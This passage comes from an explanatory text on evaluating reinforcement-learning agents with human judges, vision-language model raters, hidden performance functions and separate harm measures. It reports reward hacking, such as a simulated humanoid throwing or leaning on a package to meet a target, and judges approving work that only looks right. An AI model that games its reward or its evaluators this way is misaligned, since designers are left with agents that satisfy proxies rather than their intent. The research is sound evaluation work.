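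This method can catch failures that nobody predicted. A judge who sees an agent wreck a village for building materials can mark it down without a rule against it. The method also comes closer than return to measuring preference, provided that the judges understand the task and can see what matters. They will miss rare failures that the recordings don't contain and harms that video doesn't show. They may also approve work that only looks right, as the judges in Wen and colleagues' study did.

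The main drawback is the time judging takes. Ten agents make 45 pairs. If judges compare each pair ten times, watching two three-minute videos each time, they need 45 hours in total, and each new agent requires more judging. The ratings are also relative, so the best agent in a weak field can still be bad at the task. Adding recordings of competent human players to the comparisons would give readers a better idea of what a rating means.

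### A model as the judge

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can do the same work much faster. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) recorded five videos of each trained policy and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate each video four times, from 1 to 5, on how well the behaviour followed a written instruction. They averaged the ratings and rescaled them into an "alignment rate" between 0 and 1, which they reported next to the share of runs that completed the task.

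They used these measures to compare ways of writing reward functions automatically. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, revises a reward function after a model has watched the resulting behaviour. An earlier system, Eureka, revises it using only numbers. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, Eureka's agents succeeded slightly more often, but their alignment rate was 0.47, compared with 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent. One instruction told the humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka's humanoid threw the package, which counts as success if only the package's final position matters. With an early reward function from the Reward Design Agent, the humanoid also completed this task every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso, and the alignment rate was 0.30. Further revisions raised this to 0.68.

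Rating each video four times averages out the judge's inconsistency but does not correct a mistake it makes every time. Five videos are also a small sample. If a humanoid drops the package in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five videos shows a drop.

The design of the comparison may also have introduced bias. The Reward Design Agent used GPT-5 to watch videos and revise the rewards, and GPT-4.1 then scored the results. Two models from the same company may make similar mistakes, so part of the measured improvement could come from fitting the rewards to what such models rate highly, an advantage Eureka didn't have. The thrown package suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because anyone watching could see that throwing it broke the instruction.

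### A score that the agent never receives

In DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test games from 2017, the agent learns from an ordinary reward function, and a "performance function" hidden from the agent measures what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The reward covers only reaching the goal quickly. The performance function also subtracts points if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved out. An agent that takes the shortest route therefore earns a high return and a lower performance score.

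Many later experiments use the same arrangement. The true reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests is a hidden performance function, and so is the damage score for the three servers in the cyber-defence study. Such a function takes almost no compute to run and always returns the same score for the same behaviour. It detects only the failures its author anticipated, including any that wouldn't be visible on video.

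It also assumes that the designer can write down what the reward omits. A designer who could do that for a real task would usually add it to the reward. Hidden functions are therefore better for testing whether a training method avoids a known type of failure than for deciding whether a particular agent is ready to use. They also must not influence the researchers' choices. If a team trains twenty agents and publishes the one with the best performance score, it has selected for that score, even though no agent received it.

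### Task success and harms in separate columns

Researchers can also report several results without adding them up, as the MACHIAVELLI benchmark does with points, power and ethical violations. Muslimani, Du and colleagues did this for agents in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They wanted some agents to drive aggressively and others timidly, and measured collisions, departures from the track, overtaking attempts and final position.

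Compared with agents trained on the simulator's default reward, the timid agents had fewer collisions, left the track less often, tried to overtake less and finished in worse positions. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often than the default agents, but they didn't try to overtake significantly more or finish significantly higher. Judging the agents only by finishing position would make the timid ones look like failures and miss the extra risk the aggressive ones took.

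In a separate experiment, agents had to drive fast on an empty track. The new method cut the average lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds and the number of incomplete laps from 5.0 to 1.2. The number of incomplete laps matters because an agent could also have gained speed by taking corners so fast that it often failed to finish.

Reporting each measure in a separate column lets readers decide how much each one matters, and they may care more about collisions than the researcher did. It also makes agents harder to compare, because often no agent is best in every column. Each harm needs its own definition and detector, and any harm that isn't measured goes unreported. Adding measures also makes a false positive more likely. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, we should expect about one "significant" difference between two identical agents. Muslimani, Du and colleagues adjusted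 their statistics for this.

### Human and model judges are proxies too

A sceptic can object that replacing return with one of these measures may only replace one faulty proxy with another, since a person's choice between two videos, a model's rating and a hidden function are all stand-ins for what people want. Muslimani and colleagues concede that TAC could mislead a designer if the person's stated preferences don't match what she believes.

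The objection holds for each measure on its own, but different measures may fail on different agents. Suppose a researcher who judges agents by their return approves one in five bad agents, and a panel of judges also approves one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of bad agents pass both tests. If the panel approves exactly the same bad agents as the researcher, 20% still pass, so adding the panel doesn't screen out any more of them.

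A second measure therefore helps more when it measures something the first does not. The robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm could have passed both a human judge and a vision-language model watching the same video, but a force sensor would have detected the excess force, so one judge and one sensor would test that robot better than ten judges.

The same reasoning applies to reward functions. When there is no reference reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models by several methods and grouping those that are close together under EPIC. They argue that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods produced similar results. This is less convincing if all the models were trained on the same people's choices, because if those people favour long answers, every model in the group may have learned to score them higher.

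Training on a measure also makes it less independent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues turned TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC, which adjusts a reward model to make its rankings match a person's. Because the training is designed to produce a high TAC on the comparisons it uses, a high score on those comparisons is weak evidence that the reward model is good. They evaluated the Lunar Lander reward models by landings instead, much as Frick and colleagues judged their chatbots by new votes. Agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with the usual training objective, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the simulation's default reward, they landed every time.
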